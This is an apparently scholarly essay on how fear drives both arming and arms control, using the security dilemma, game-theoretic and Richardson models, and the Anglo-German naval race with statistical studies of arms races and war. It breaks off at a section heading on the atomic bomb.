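# Fear, arms races and the control of dangerous technology: nuclear weapons and AI

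## How fear can drive both arming and arms control

An arms race is a competitive build-up of weapons in which each side arms largely in response to the other. Arms control covers the agreements by which states limit weapons, or their testing, spread or use; disarmament goes further and reduces or abolishes the weapons. Fear is a common explanation for both arming and arms control, since governments have built weapons and signed treaties because they were afraid. Knowing that a government is afraid therefore does little to predict which it will do, unless one also knows what it fears.

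Fear of the rival is the expectation that another state will use its arms or technological lead to do harm. Fear of the technology is the expectation that a weapon or system will cause catastrophe whoever owns it. Fear of the rival is usually a reason to arm and fear of the technology a reason for restraint, but either can have the opposite effect. A government that distrusts its rival may want a treaty because it would constrain the rival. A government that dreads a technology may hurry to build it because it expects to handle the technology more carefully than its rival would. Both fears have accompanied nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and both appear in arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

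### From caution to an arms race

The argument that fear produces arms races has four premises.

1. No state can be sure of another state's intentions.
2. Arms that a state buys for its own defence can look like preparation for an attack.
3. A state that sees such arms, and cannot rule out an attack, arms itself.
4. Its rival sees those new arms and reasons in the same way.

If all four conditions hold, two states that both want to be left alone can end up more heavily armed, poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When a state acts to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Herz attributed this to human groups living side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry about attack or domination, so each gathers power to escape the power of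 the others, and they keep doing so because none ever feels entirely secure. He thought the dilemma was as old as human society and that the atomic stand-off of his day was its extreme form.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but attributed it to fear itself and to what he saw as universal human sinfulness. He considered the predicament the root of all war, a claim Herz did not make. The standard counter-example is the Second World War, because Hitler's Germany was not a frightened state that its neighbours had misread.

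Most later work on the security dilemma starts from the version in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). Jervis contrasts states with people living inside a country. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. One state's defences can therefore threaten others even when nobody misunderstands anything. A government also cannot be sure what a rival will want in ten years, even if it knows exactly what the rival wants today, because no government can bind its successors.

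Misunderstanding makes matters worse. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so if the rival objects or arms itself, the government concludes that the rival must be an aggressor. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that any nation which felt the treaty was aimed at it should recall the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By this reasoning, any Soviet alarm about the treaty was evidence of guilt.

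### When the dilemma is severe and when it is mild

States have often lived next to each other for decades without an arms race, though Herz's account makes the security dilemma sound inescapable. Jervis used two variables to explain why some states race and others don't.

The offence–defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier with the weapons of the time. It affects arms races and crises separately. In a race, the effect depends on how much a state must spend to cancel out an extra dollar of its rival's attacking forces. If it must spend less than a dollar, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it and the build-up settles down. In a crisis, the effect depends on whether striking first gives an advantage. If it does, a government that would much rather have peace may still attack, since waiting could mean losing.

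The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a frightened state can buy forts and fixed guns to protect itself without threatening anyone, and its neighbours can see what it has bought. States that are content with what they have can then recognise each other, get warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons.

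The two variables combine into four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Security comes only from menacing others; races are likely, and crises tempt both sides to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. A state's arms add more to its own safety than they take from its rival's. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

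Jervis thought that the milder dilemma in the upper right matched most periods of history. His example of the doubly dangerous situation is Europe before 1914, when leaders believed that attack had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. Trenches and machine guns then showed that defence was far stronger. He therefore also says that Europe would have been doubly stable in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the technology they already had. In this account, people act on the balance they believe in, which may be badly wrong.

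Jervis's placement of 1871 to 1914 in the doubly stable box is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the same article that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive weapons in Europe for most of that period. The distinction is hard to draw in general. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who spent years in the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive but covered its advancing army. Jervis concedes that there is no simple way to tell whether offense or defense has the advantage, and that the evidence from the 1973 war did not settle the question for conventional weapons. Some critics doubt that the balance between the two explains much at all, since attackers and defenders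 can use most weapons equally well. The distinction probably works only for a limited set of cases that arms control can use, such as fortifications, which are defensive, and heavy mobile siege guns, which are offensive.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither side can protect its cities, but each can retaliate after absorbing an attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. An attack therefore makes no sense, and the effect is much the same as if defence had the advantage. By the same logic, a shield over one side's cities is an offensive weapon, because that side could strike without suffering retaliation.

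A treaty can change these variables. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, while an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases. Each government wanted security for its own possessions and was willing to grant the other the same. The agreement did not depend on fear of the technology, since neither government thought battleships would bring catastrophe regardless of who owned them.

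### Two models of the rival

Politicians usually argue about what the other side is like, and rarely about the offence–defence balance. Under the spiral model, the rival is mainly afraid, so arming provokes it, while restraint and reassurance lower the risk of war. Under the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and exploits restraint, so arming lowers the risk. According to lecture notes that MIT OpenCourseWare published for a 2017 course on American foreign policy, both models hold that states bring on wars through policies they wrongly expect will make the other side comply. The mistaken policy is a threat in the spiral model and a concession in the deterrence model.

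The spiral model and the security dilemma are related but distinct. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which means that a spiral can start between governments that make no mistakes. Notes for another MIT OpenCourseWare course use "spiral" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treat tragic conflicts, which come from real competition for security, separately. The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. Talks, hotlines and notice of military exercises, known as confidence-building measures, reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. They may be enough if two governments have misread each other, but they will not help much if each has correctly seen that the other's weapons could destroy it. In that case, the weapons themselves have to change.

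Several kinds of evidence bear on which model fits a given rival, and all of them are less decisive than one would like.

The most direct way to tell an insecure state from an aggressor is to see how it responds to a concession. According to Jervis, an insecure state will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and reply in kind if they confront it, whereas an aggressor will take the concession and carry on as before. The test is dangerous if the state making the concession misjudges its rival. In the 1930s Britain had concluded that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and it treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. Small concessions make the test less risky, since either side can stop after the first betrayal.

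Observers also judge a rival's intentions by the kind of arms it buys. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that no combination of powers could any longer attack Germany successfully, and asked what further arms could be for. His reasoning was sound, but Japanese delegates had reasoned the same way at the London naval conference of 1930, when the United States would allow Japan only 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers instead of the 70 percent Japan wanted. They said the extra margin would make an American attack possible. American naval officers agreed that the ratio endangered Japan's supremacy in its home waters, so the Japanese were right about what the ships could do, but they could not infer from this what the Americans intended.

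A large arsenal is weaker evidence of aggressive aims than it seems. In *Arming and Arms Races*, the political scientist James Fearon (2011) modelled a race between a "greedy" state, which values conquest for its own sake, and a state that seeks only security. The security seeker arms more on average, because it has to deter an attack, whereas the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army that it will not be able to use. If that is right, an observer who assumed that the state with the bigger army was the more aggressive one would often be wrong. However, the model assumes that each side knows what the other wants, which real governments are unsure of.

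Good Authority's *Good to know spiral and deterrence in international conflicts* concludes that leaders can rarely know which situation they are in, and that they mistake each for the other. Once archives open, historians can check whether officials privately wrote about an attack they expected or territory they planned to take, but leaders deciding at the time could not see those papers.

### A game with numbers

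A simple game shows how much trust restraint requires and how each of the two fears affects the choice. Jervis starts from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Here two states take the hunters' place, and each chooses between restraint and arming. The game is the same for both states, and the payoffs to one of them are as follows.

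| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two rival states each value mutual restraint at 4, arming while the other holds back at 3, mutual arming at 2, and holding back while the other arms at 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back will arm, even though both states prefer mutual restraint.

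Each state is also guessing how much the other trusts it. If each suspects that the other's trust is below 2/3, both arm, and each takes the other's arming as confirmation. Voicing the suspicion makes the problem worse, because it gives the other state a better reason to arm.

Changing one payoff at a time moves the threshold.

| Change to the game | Restraint is better if | Chance of rival's restraint must exceed |
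|---|---|---|
| None | 4p > p + 2 | 2/3 |
| Restraint alone pays −4 instead of 0 | 8p − 4 > p + 2 | 6/7 |
| Building costs the builder 1, because the technology is dangerous | 4p > p + 1 | 1/3 |
| The danger costs both sides 1 as soon as either builds | 5p − 1 > p + 1 | 1/2 |
| Arming alone pays 5 instead of 3 | 4p > 3p + 2 | no chance is high enough |

Fear of the rival enters the game as a low p and as a terrible payoff for being the only one unarmed. Jervis considers the second the strongest driver of the dilemma. He cites the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, which implies a payoff near 0. Its advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. With a payoff that bad, a government needs to be nearly sure its rival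 will hold back before it does the same.

Fear of the technology lowers the payoff from building, and its effect depends on who is in danger. When only the builder is at risk, as with a plant that may blow up on its own soil, the threshold falls to 1/3 at a danger of 1 and to zero at a danger of 2, where any chance of the rival's restraint is enough. When everyone is at risk, restraint protects a state less, since it still suffers if its rival goes ahead. The threshold is then 1/2 at a danger of 1, 2/5 at 2 and 1/5 at 7, and it never reaches zero. (This assumes that two programmes are no more dangerous than one. If each programme adds its own danger of 1 to both sides, the threshold returns to 1/3.) A catastrophe that would strike everybody therefore makes arms control easier, but some trust is still needed. The danger helps most when both governments believe in it, because each then also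 has grounds to expect restraint from the other. If only one of them is afraid, its own threshold falls, but it has no more reason to expect restraint from its rival.

The last row of the table shows a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. A state that arms alone gets 5, so it prefers arming alone to mutual restraint, and arming is better whatever its rival does. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if neither armed. Trust cannot solve this in a single round, but repetition can. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, taking 5 once and getting 2 in every later round is worse than a steady 4, provided the chance of another round stays above 1/3.

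Verification, the means by which parties check that an agreement is being kept, affects both p and the threshold. Inspectors raise p, and their warnings give a state time to respond if its rival cheats. If that raises the payoff for being the only side to show restraint from 0 to 1, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

The numbers are invented, and governments rank outcomes without calculating like this. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building after considering what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, but it left out the case in which neither did.

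### Richardson's equations

The game is about a single decision. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who turned to the study of war, described instead how arms levels move over time. Call the two sides' arms x and y. In the symmetric version of his model, the rates of change are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The coefficient k measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and a measures how strongly the cost of its own arms and public resistance to them hold it back. The term g represents any motive to arm that would remain even if the rival had no arms, which Richardson thought of as grievance. The build-up stops when both rates are zero. If the two sides have equal arms, this happens when each has g/(a − k).

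If a and g are both 1, the two sides settle at 2 units of arms each when k is 0.5, and at 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, there is no stable level, because reaction to the rival at least matches the restraining effect of cost and g keeps pushing arms upwards. The stable level rises faster as k approaches 1. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 adds one unit to each side's arms, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight. The model can also be used to calculate how much of the pressure sustaining each side's arms comes from its rival, which is half when k is 0.5 and nine-tenths when k is 0.9.

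Fearon fairly objects that the states in Richardson's equations react automatically. They do not decide how much to build, and they can never use what they have built. In his own model, two states choose in each period whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack, and an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Both sides build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. That level is the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). Each side stops at 1 unit if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, at 2 units if it needs two to one, and at 3 if it needs one and a half to one. As m approaches 1, the level rises without limit. In a fuller version of the model, the two states may fight at the outset because they expect to lose less by fighting than by building up to a stable level. This is more likely where attack is easy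 and both sides want territory.

This supports the claim about the offence–defence balance from a different starting point, and it adds a reason for verification. Both sides keep building because either could gain a head start before the other noticed. Better monitoring shrinks that head start, so the race can stop at a lower level.

### Arming without fear

Richardson's g is a reminder that states would own weapons even if nobody frightened them. At least three other explanations compete with fear.

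Some states arm because they want to take what belongs to others. Germany in the 1930s looked for ways around a military stalemate because stalemate favoured the existing borders, which Hitler meant to change. The desire for gain is hard to separate from fear when leaders believe their country is safe only if it grows. The General Board of the US Navy declared in 1920 that a nation must advance or fall back in world position, and a government that believes this can describe any expansion as self-defence.

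Prestige is another motive for arming. As First Lord of the Admiralty, Winston Churchill complained of small states that bought great warships to play a part in world affairs, not because they needed them for safety. "It is sport to them," he said. "It is death to us." The motives mix, since ships that one country buys for show can still threaten another. In 1930 a French diplomat even defined security to include the world's respect and everything else that makes up a nation's grandeur, a definition under which two countries could hardly both be secure.

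Domestic pressures also affect how much a state arms. Arms manufacturers, armed services and the politicians whose districts depend on them may value weapons for the money and jobs. Jervis notes that states content with the status quo find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex pushes for arms. He also notes the opposite effect, in which a state whose voters want the money spent on other things acts as if it were less vulnerable than it is.

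These explanations predict different things. A state that arms out of fear of a rival should respond when the rival speeds up or slows down, and should buy weapons that would help against that rival. If its spending follows the business cycle, or continues after the rival has stopped, domestic industry is a better explanation. If it prefers large, visible weapons to useful ones, prestige is a better explanation. Real programmes usually have several causes, and admirals or manufacturers who want ships for other reasons can use fear of a rival to argue for them.

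### Five questions for any case

The same five questions apply to any test of the fear argument, whether on the battleships of 1906 or the AI models of 2026.

Presidents, generals, scientists and voters in the same country may fear different things, and it matters whether the people who fear the technology are the ones making decisions about it.

Threat perception is a judgement of another actor's ability and intention to do harm, and it can be right about one and wrong about the other. Threat inflation means believing that a threat is greater than the evidence available at the time supports, or presenting it that way. A fear can therefore turn out to be mistaken without having been inflated.

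Fear may lead to new weapons, a treaty, both at once or nothing, so a speech about the danger is not enough to establish what policy followed.

Counting weapons does not show whether the risk rose or fell, because missiles that can survive an attack add to the total but remove a reason to strike first. The risk also depends on what leaders believe. Jervis suspects that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how vulnerable their own bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to use them early.

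Restraint, like arming, can have causes other than fear. Britain and France kept their forces modest for much of the period between the world wars partly because they believed defence was strong and wanted to avoid provoking Germany. But their governments were also short of money, and their armed services had lost standing and influence. A historian who looked only for fear would find some, and could easily overstate its influence.

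## The Anglo-German naval race and whether arms races lead to war

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to put pressure on Britain, and after 1906 Britain set out to outbuild it. By 1912, two years before the countries went to war, Britain had in effect won the race and Germany had turned back to its army. The race is therefore weaker proof that arms races end in war than people have taken it for since 1914. Statistical studies of many disputes are a better guide to whether arms races and wars generally go together, although it is hard to tell from them why.

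### Tirpitz's plan

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, believed that Britain was keeping Germany from becoming an equal world power. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), he wanted two German capital ships for every three British ones, enough for a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Even if Britain won such a war, it might lose so many ships that it could no longer face its other rivals, so Tirpitz expected it to prefer making concessions. The fleet was meant both to deter Britain and to coerce it, and the British could not tell from the ships which purpose mattered more.

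The law of 1898 provided for nineteen battleships, and the law of 1900 doubled the number. Both laws made the replacement of old ships automatic, so the Reichstag, the German parliament, had little chance to cut the programme later.

The plan would work only if Britain stayed on bad terms with France and Russia and could not or would not pay for a much larger fleet. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and between those two agreements, Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet. Britain then raised taxes to pay for more ships.

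The Anglo-German naval rivalry was hardly a race for its first eight years or so. British naval planners worried mainly about France and Russia until well after 1906, and Germany's first programme was not a response to a new British build-up. In Richardson's equations, that programme would come largely under g, the grievance term. Each side's reaction to the other's arms became important only later.

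HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, sped up the naval race. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where most older battleships had four. Reginald McKenna, who became First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy) in 1908, later told the House of Commons that eight ships of the new type cost the same to build as nine of the older King Edward class (Hansard, 1911). The eight new ships were much faster and had eighty 12-inch guns between them, compared with thirty-six on the nine older ones. Britain's long lead in older battleships now counted for less, and a country with good shipyards could hope to catch up. Germany moved to three large ships a year in 1906 and to four a year in 1908.

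### Crowe and Sanderson on German intentions

Two British officials had already disagreed about what Germany wanted. In a memorandum finished on 1 January 1907, Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office who had a German mother and a childhood in Germany, gave two possible explanations of German behaviour. Germany might be deliberately seeking dominance in Europe and at sea, or it might be a growing power that promoted its trade and influence without any clear plan. Crowe thought Britain did not have to decide between them, because unplanned growth could turn into a bid for dominance at any point and would be just as dangerous if it did. He compared Britain's past concessions to paying a blackmailer, who always comes back. He wrote that Britain should not dispute Germany's right to build a fleet, but should lay down two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that the contest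 was hopeless.

Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's most senior official, replied in February. He reviewed the incidents Crowe had listed and found that Germany, a touchy latecomer, had bargained hard, often after British provocation. He suggested that the Empire must look to a foreigner reading the British newspapers like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes, who screamed whenever anyone came near. He thought it would be a misfortune if Germany came to believe that Britain would block it wherever it tried to expand.

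Crowe's advice fits the deterrence model and Sanderson's the spiral model. But Crowe's case rests on what Germany would be able to do and on the chance that its aims would change, so it doesn't depend on Germany being aggressive. That makes it harder to refute, but also means that hardly anything Germany did could have reassured him. Crowe was nearer the truth about the navy, since Tirpitz did intend to use it to extract concessions. Sanderson was right that Germans were afraid. They feared that Britain would destroy their fleet in harbour before it was ready, as the British had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807.

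### The scare of 1909

Battleships took at least two years to build, so in 1909 the Admiralty had to decide how many it would need in 1912, which depended on how many Germany would have by then. In March 1909 McKenna told the Commons that Britain was no longer sure how fast the Germans were building, and that German yards had become so productive that British yards would struggle to keep up (The Spectator, 1909).

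His worry had some basis. A letter in The Spectator (1909) summarised his case that Germany had ordered four battleships of its 1909 programme early, the previous autumn, and had already laid the keel of one. At that pace, it might have seventeen dreadnoughts in April 1912 instead of thirteen. Britain expected to have sixteen, or twenty if it built four extra, alongside forty older battleships. The government asked for four ships at once and for power to order the other four if necessary.

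The German government denied that it was speeding up its shipbuilding. In a question recorded in Hansard (1909), a member of Parliament cited its declaration that it would not have thirteen dreadnoughts, including battle cruisers, until the end of 1912. The dates on which the German navy commissioned its ships show whether that was true.

| | Date | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|---|
| British estimate without acceleration | April 1912 | 13 |
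| British estimate with acceleration | April 1912 | 17 |
| Ships in commission | April 1912 | 9 |
| German declaration | End of 1912 | 13 |
| Ships in commission | End of 1912 | 13 |

The higher British figure was almost double the real one. Whether this was threat inflation depends on who was speaking. The government had evidence of early orders and presented seventeen as a possibility. According to *Naval Rivalry* (1909), a report of the debate in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, McKenna said he believed the Germans were collecting materials for only two of the four ships. The Germans said they had placed orders early to get better prices. Opposition politicians and newspapers treated the possibility as a forecast and campaigned for all eight ships. Grey, the foreign secretary, suggested that each side let the other's naval attachés see ships under construction, which would have settled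 the matter, but Germany did not agree.

The scare also weakened the politicians who wanted to spend less. *Navy Challenged*, another press report from that March, describes most of the parliamentary Reduction of Armaments Committee and the Labour party as wavering in their plan to vote against the estimates. They had objected to the cost of battleships. Hardly anyone feared the ships themselves, so fear of the technology did not counter the fear of Germany.

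In July 1909 the government decided to build the four extra ships. By March 1910, McKenna counted only thirteen dreadnoughts completed or under construction in Germany, and he denied ever having forecast seventeen (Hansard, 1910). The following year, the Liberal member Robert Harcourt asked why Britain had gone ahead with the extra ships when the only stated reason had been that Germany might have seventeen. McKenna said that the answer was too long for question time (Hansard, 1911). By July 1909 the government had also argued that Austria-Hungary and Italy were starting to build dreadnoughts. The arms industry had raised concerns about Germany too. Herbert Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been warning the Admiralty since 1906 about the growth of the German arms firm Krupp.

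Britain still had reasons to build that did not depend on the false alarm. McKenna said in July 1909 that Germany had provided for fourteen large armoured ships since 1905 and Britain for only twelve (Hansard, 1909).

### The Haldane mission and the end of the race

Both governments wanted to spend less and tried several times to reach an agreement. Early in 1912 the banker Ernest Cassel went to Berlin to sound out the Kaiser, and in February Richard Haldane, the British war minister, followed. The talks failed because neither side would make the concession the other wanted. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war on the Continent, but Britain would promise only not to attack Germany or join an unprovoked attack on it, since a wider promise would have ended its understanding with France. Germany was also about to pass a new navy bill, which added three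 battleships and kept more ships ready for action all year, and Tirpitz had enough influence with the Kaiser to block any deal that required giving up the bill.

Mistrust was therefore only part of the problem. In the stag hunt described in the previous section, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and need only trust each other to achieve it. In 1912, Britain wanted to keep its naval superiority for less money, while Germany wanted political concessions in return for accepting that superiority, and inspections could not have resolved this disagreement.

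Winston Churchill, who took over the Admiralty in October 1911, later proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither side would start new battleships. 1914-1918-online dismisses the idea as propaganda, but International Churchill Society (2015) quotes the German ambassador in London, who reported that Churchill meant the offer to be "taken completely seriously". Churchill Archive's *The Origins of The First World War* suggests how both accounts could be partly true: Churchill was open to a deal but doubted it would hold, and he kept campaigning for more ships.

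The race eased without a treaty. In the winter of 1911–12 Germany gave its army priority over dreadnoughts, and in 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he would accept ten German battleships for every sixteen British. At the outbreak of war Britain had forty-five dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had twenty-six, fewer than the thirty that Tirpitz's ratio would have required. According to Churchill Archive, Britain would probably have cut its naval spending in 1915 if peace had lasted.

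### Ships or armies in 1914

The arms race on land sped up as the naval race slowed. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, argues that the land race was more directly connected to the outbreak and timing of the war than the naval race. Total military spending by the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, and most of the increase went to armies.

Stevenson dates the start of the arms race on land to 1910, when Russia, recovering from its defeat by Japan, reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. Russia wanted a more efficient army that it could use in any direction, but planners in Berlin and Vienna mainly noticed the faster mobilisation. Germany passed laws enlarging its army in 1912 and 1913, France responded in 1913 by lengthening conscript service from two years to three, and Russia adopted a "Great Programme" of expansion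 in 1914. Diplomatic crises in Morocco and the Balkans helped drive each round.

By 1914 German leaders believed that their army was in a good position that would not last. France's longer service term had filled its army with raw conscripts, but would make it stronger by 1916. New railways would let Russia move its mobilised divisions up to 30 percent faster by 1917 or 1918. Germany could not easily respond, because spending on dreadnoughts and then on the army had pushed its finances into deficit. German fears were a fairly accurate guide to what Russia and France would be able to do, but a much poorer guide to whether either intended to attack. They still made war in 1914 look better than war in 1917. Meanwhile, France and Russia felt strong enough to stop backing down.

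*Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014) says that British fear of the German navy and German fear of Russian arms contributed heavily to the war's outbreak and spread. Stevenson agrees that the naval race was a major reason why the British government and public accepted war with Germany. The two views are compatible if the land race helps to explain why a Balkan crisis became a continental war in the summer of 1914, and the naval race helps to explain why Britain joined it.

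Fear was not the only cause of either race. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the powers also armed to intimidate each other and saw build-ups as opportunities as well as threats. Some of Stevenson's evidence supports this. Supporters of Germany's 1912 army law argued, among other things, that the navy had been useless for applying pressure in the Moroccan crisis of 1911 and that a stronger army might do better.

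### Counting races and wars

Grey concluded that the arms race had made war inevitable, and many of the peacemakers of 1919 agreed. One war cannot show whether arms races generally lead to war, so later scholars collected more cases.

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, listed thirteen arms races, from the Anglo-French naval race that began in 1840 to the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He left out the growth of the American navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it did not seem to be a response to any other country.

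Huntington thought war was less likely the longer an arms race lasted, and more likely if the race was quantitative (more of the same weapons) than qualitative (better weapons). A 1987 reprint by the Federation of American Scientists added the length and outcome of each race. The five that ended in war lasted about five years on average, three that ended in arms control lasted about ten, and those that petered out lasted about twenty.

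These figures support Huntington less than they seem to. A war cuts a race short, so races that end in war will tend to be brief even if races don't become safer as they go on. Four of the five wars are the Second World War, counted once for each pair of rivals. The reprint also classes the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, two years before the countries went to war.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, made the first well-known statistical test of whether arms races lead to war. He examined which of 99 serious disputes between major powers turned into war. He fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending, used it to estimate how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two states' growth rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. Growth of 10 percent a year in both states gave 100, while 20 percent in one and 1 percent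 in the other gave only 20.

| | War | No war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms race before the dispute** | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| **No arms race** | 3 | 68 | 71 |

War followed 82 percent of the disputes that involved an arms race and 4 percent of those that did not. Few findings about war are nearly that strong, and critics soon looked for what had produced this one.

Erich Weede objected in 1980 that Wallace had counted by pairs of states. When several powers fought one war, each opposing pair became a separate case, so the two world wars accounted for a large share of the 26 wars in the table. Such cases are not independent, because Germany's arming before 1914 raised its score against Britain, France and Russia at once, and the July crisis then led to a war that was counted separately for each of them.

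Paul Diehl added in 1983 that multiplying two states' growth rates could make a one-sided build-up count as a race. A state growing by 50 percent a year and a rival growing by 2 percent score 100, the same as two states that each grow by 10 percent. Diehl merged the pairs of states that belonged to the same war, and counted a build-up as mutual only if both sides raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. With these changes, the association between arms races and war almost disappeared. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and ten of the thirteen wars occurred without a mutual build-up.

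In 1997 Susan Sample tried to settle the argument using data on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1993 and more than one measure of a build-up. She again found that disputes were more likely to end in war after a mutual build-up, though the link was weaker than the one Wallace found. Often the first dispute during a build-up ended peacefully, but a later one between the same states led to war within five years. Most of the exceptions came after 1945, when the main rivals had nuclear weapons.

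All these studies began with disputes, so they left out any cases in which arming deterred a rival from starting one. Their samples therefore lean towards cases in which deterrence had already partly failed. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this problem by using the political scientist William Thompson's list of states that regarded each other as rivals and studying every year of each rivalry, including years without disputes. They counted a race when both rivals increased military spending or troop numbers by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Rivals in a race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arming usually keeps the peace.

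In 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl compared arms races inside and outside rivalries. They found that arms races went with a higher risk of war mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time. Huntington had linked length to a lower risk of war, but he was writing about the length of the arms race rather than the rivalry.

### Why the numbers do not settle the cause

Two states that expect to fight will arm, and they may then fight for the reasons that made them expect it. Suppose that 40 of 100 disputes are over something vital and 60 over something minor. States arm before 32 of the vital disputes and 6 of the minor ones. Half the vital disputes lead to war whether or not the states have armed, and none of the minor ones do. War follows 16 of the 38 disputes with a race (42 percent) and 4 of the 62 without one (6 percent). A researcher who did not know what the disputes were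 about would conclude that races make war more than six times as likely, although arming has no effect in this example.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample along these lines. They called for tests that included smaller states and other causes of war, and that could show whether the link between races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The rivalry studies partly meet this demand, since they compare states that are already enemies. But enemies may still arm in the years when they have most reason to expect an attack. Wallace himself claimed for certain only that races are an early warning of war, which they can be without causing it.

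Historical cases offer better evidence that an arms race can bring war closer. In 1870, as in 1914, generals told their governments that the moment was favourable. Stevenson shows that the Prussian chief of staff preferred to fight before France could increase its manpower and modernise its weapons. By 1939 Hitler accepted that he was losing the arms race and decided to risk a general war anyway, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* In each case hostility made war possible, and the race gave one side a reason to fight sooner. Yet the Continental build-up between 1887 and 1893 began in much the same way and ended in a fairly stable balance at a higher level of armament. A race seems most dangerous when one side expects to fall behind but believes it can still win a war.

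### Arming that a state needs and arming that it does not

Even if some arms races cause wars, a state may be right to take part in one. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state in its situation to protect itself and its other vital interests. If so, the state is better off arming than holding back, even though arming may provoke a war. Glaser calls a race "dangerous" only when the build-up does not suit the state's situation, and so makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely.

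Britain's naval building mostly passes his test. Britain imported much of its food and had a small army, so losing control of the sea could have meant losing the war, whatever Germany intended. The four extra ships of 1909 are harder to defend because the reason given for them had disappeared.

Germany's naval buildup was a poor strategic choice. Britain could afford to outbuild the German fleet, and the attempt helped push Britain towards France and Russia while using up money that the German army later needed. Critics inside and outside the German government pointed out Britain's greater wealth and the diplomatic damage at the time. Tirpitz kept going with the support of the Kaiser, the shipbuilders and a large public following, so German politics explains the buildup better than Germany's strategic position does.

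The German army laws of 1912 and 1913 are harder to judge. Russia and France were getting stronger, but the laws were partly meant to rescue a war plan that began with an invasion of France through Belgium. If a defensive plan would have protected Germany equally well, Germany needed fewer troops than it raised and had less to fear from Russian railways. To decide whether it would have, one must judge what Russia and France would have done. None of the statistical studies attempted this, and they counted British and German dreadnoughts as the same kind of arming.

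## The atomic bomb, from fear of Germany to the failed control plan of 1946

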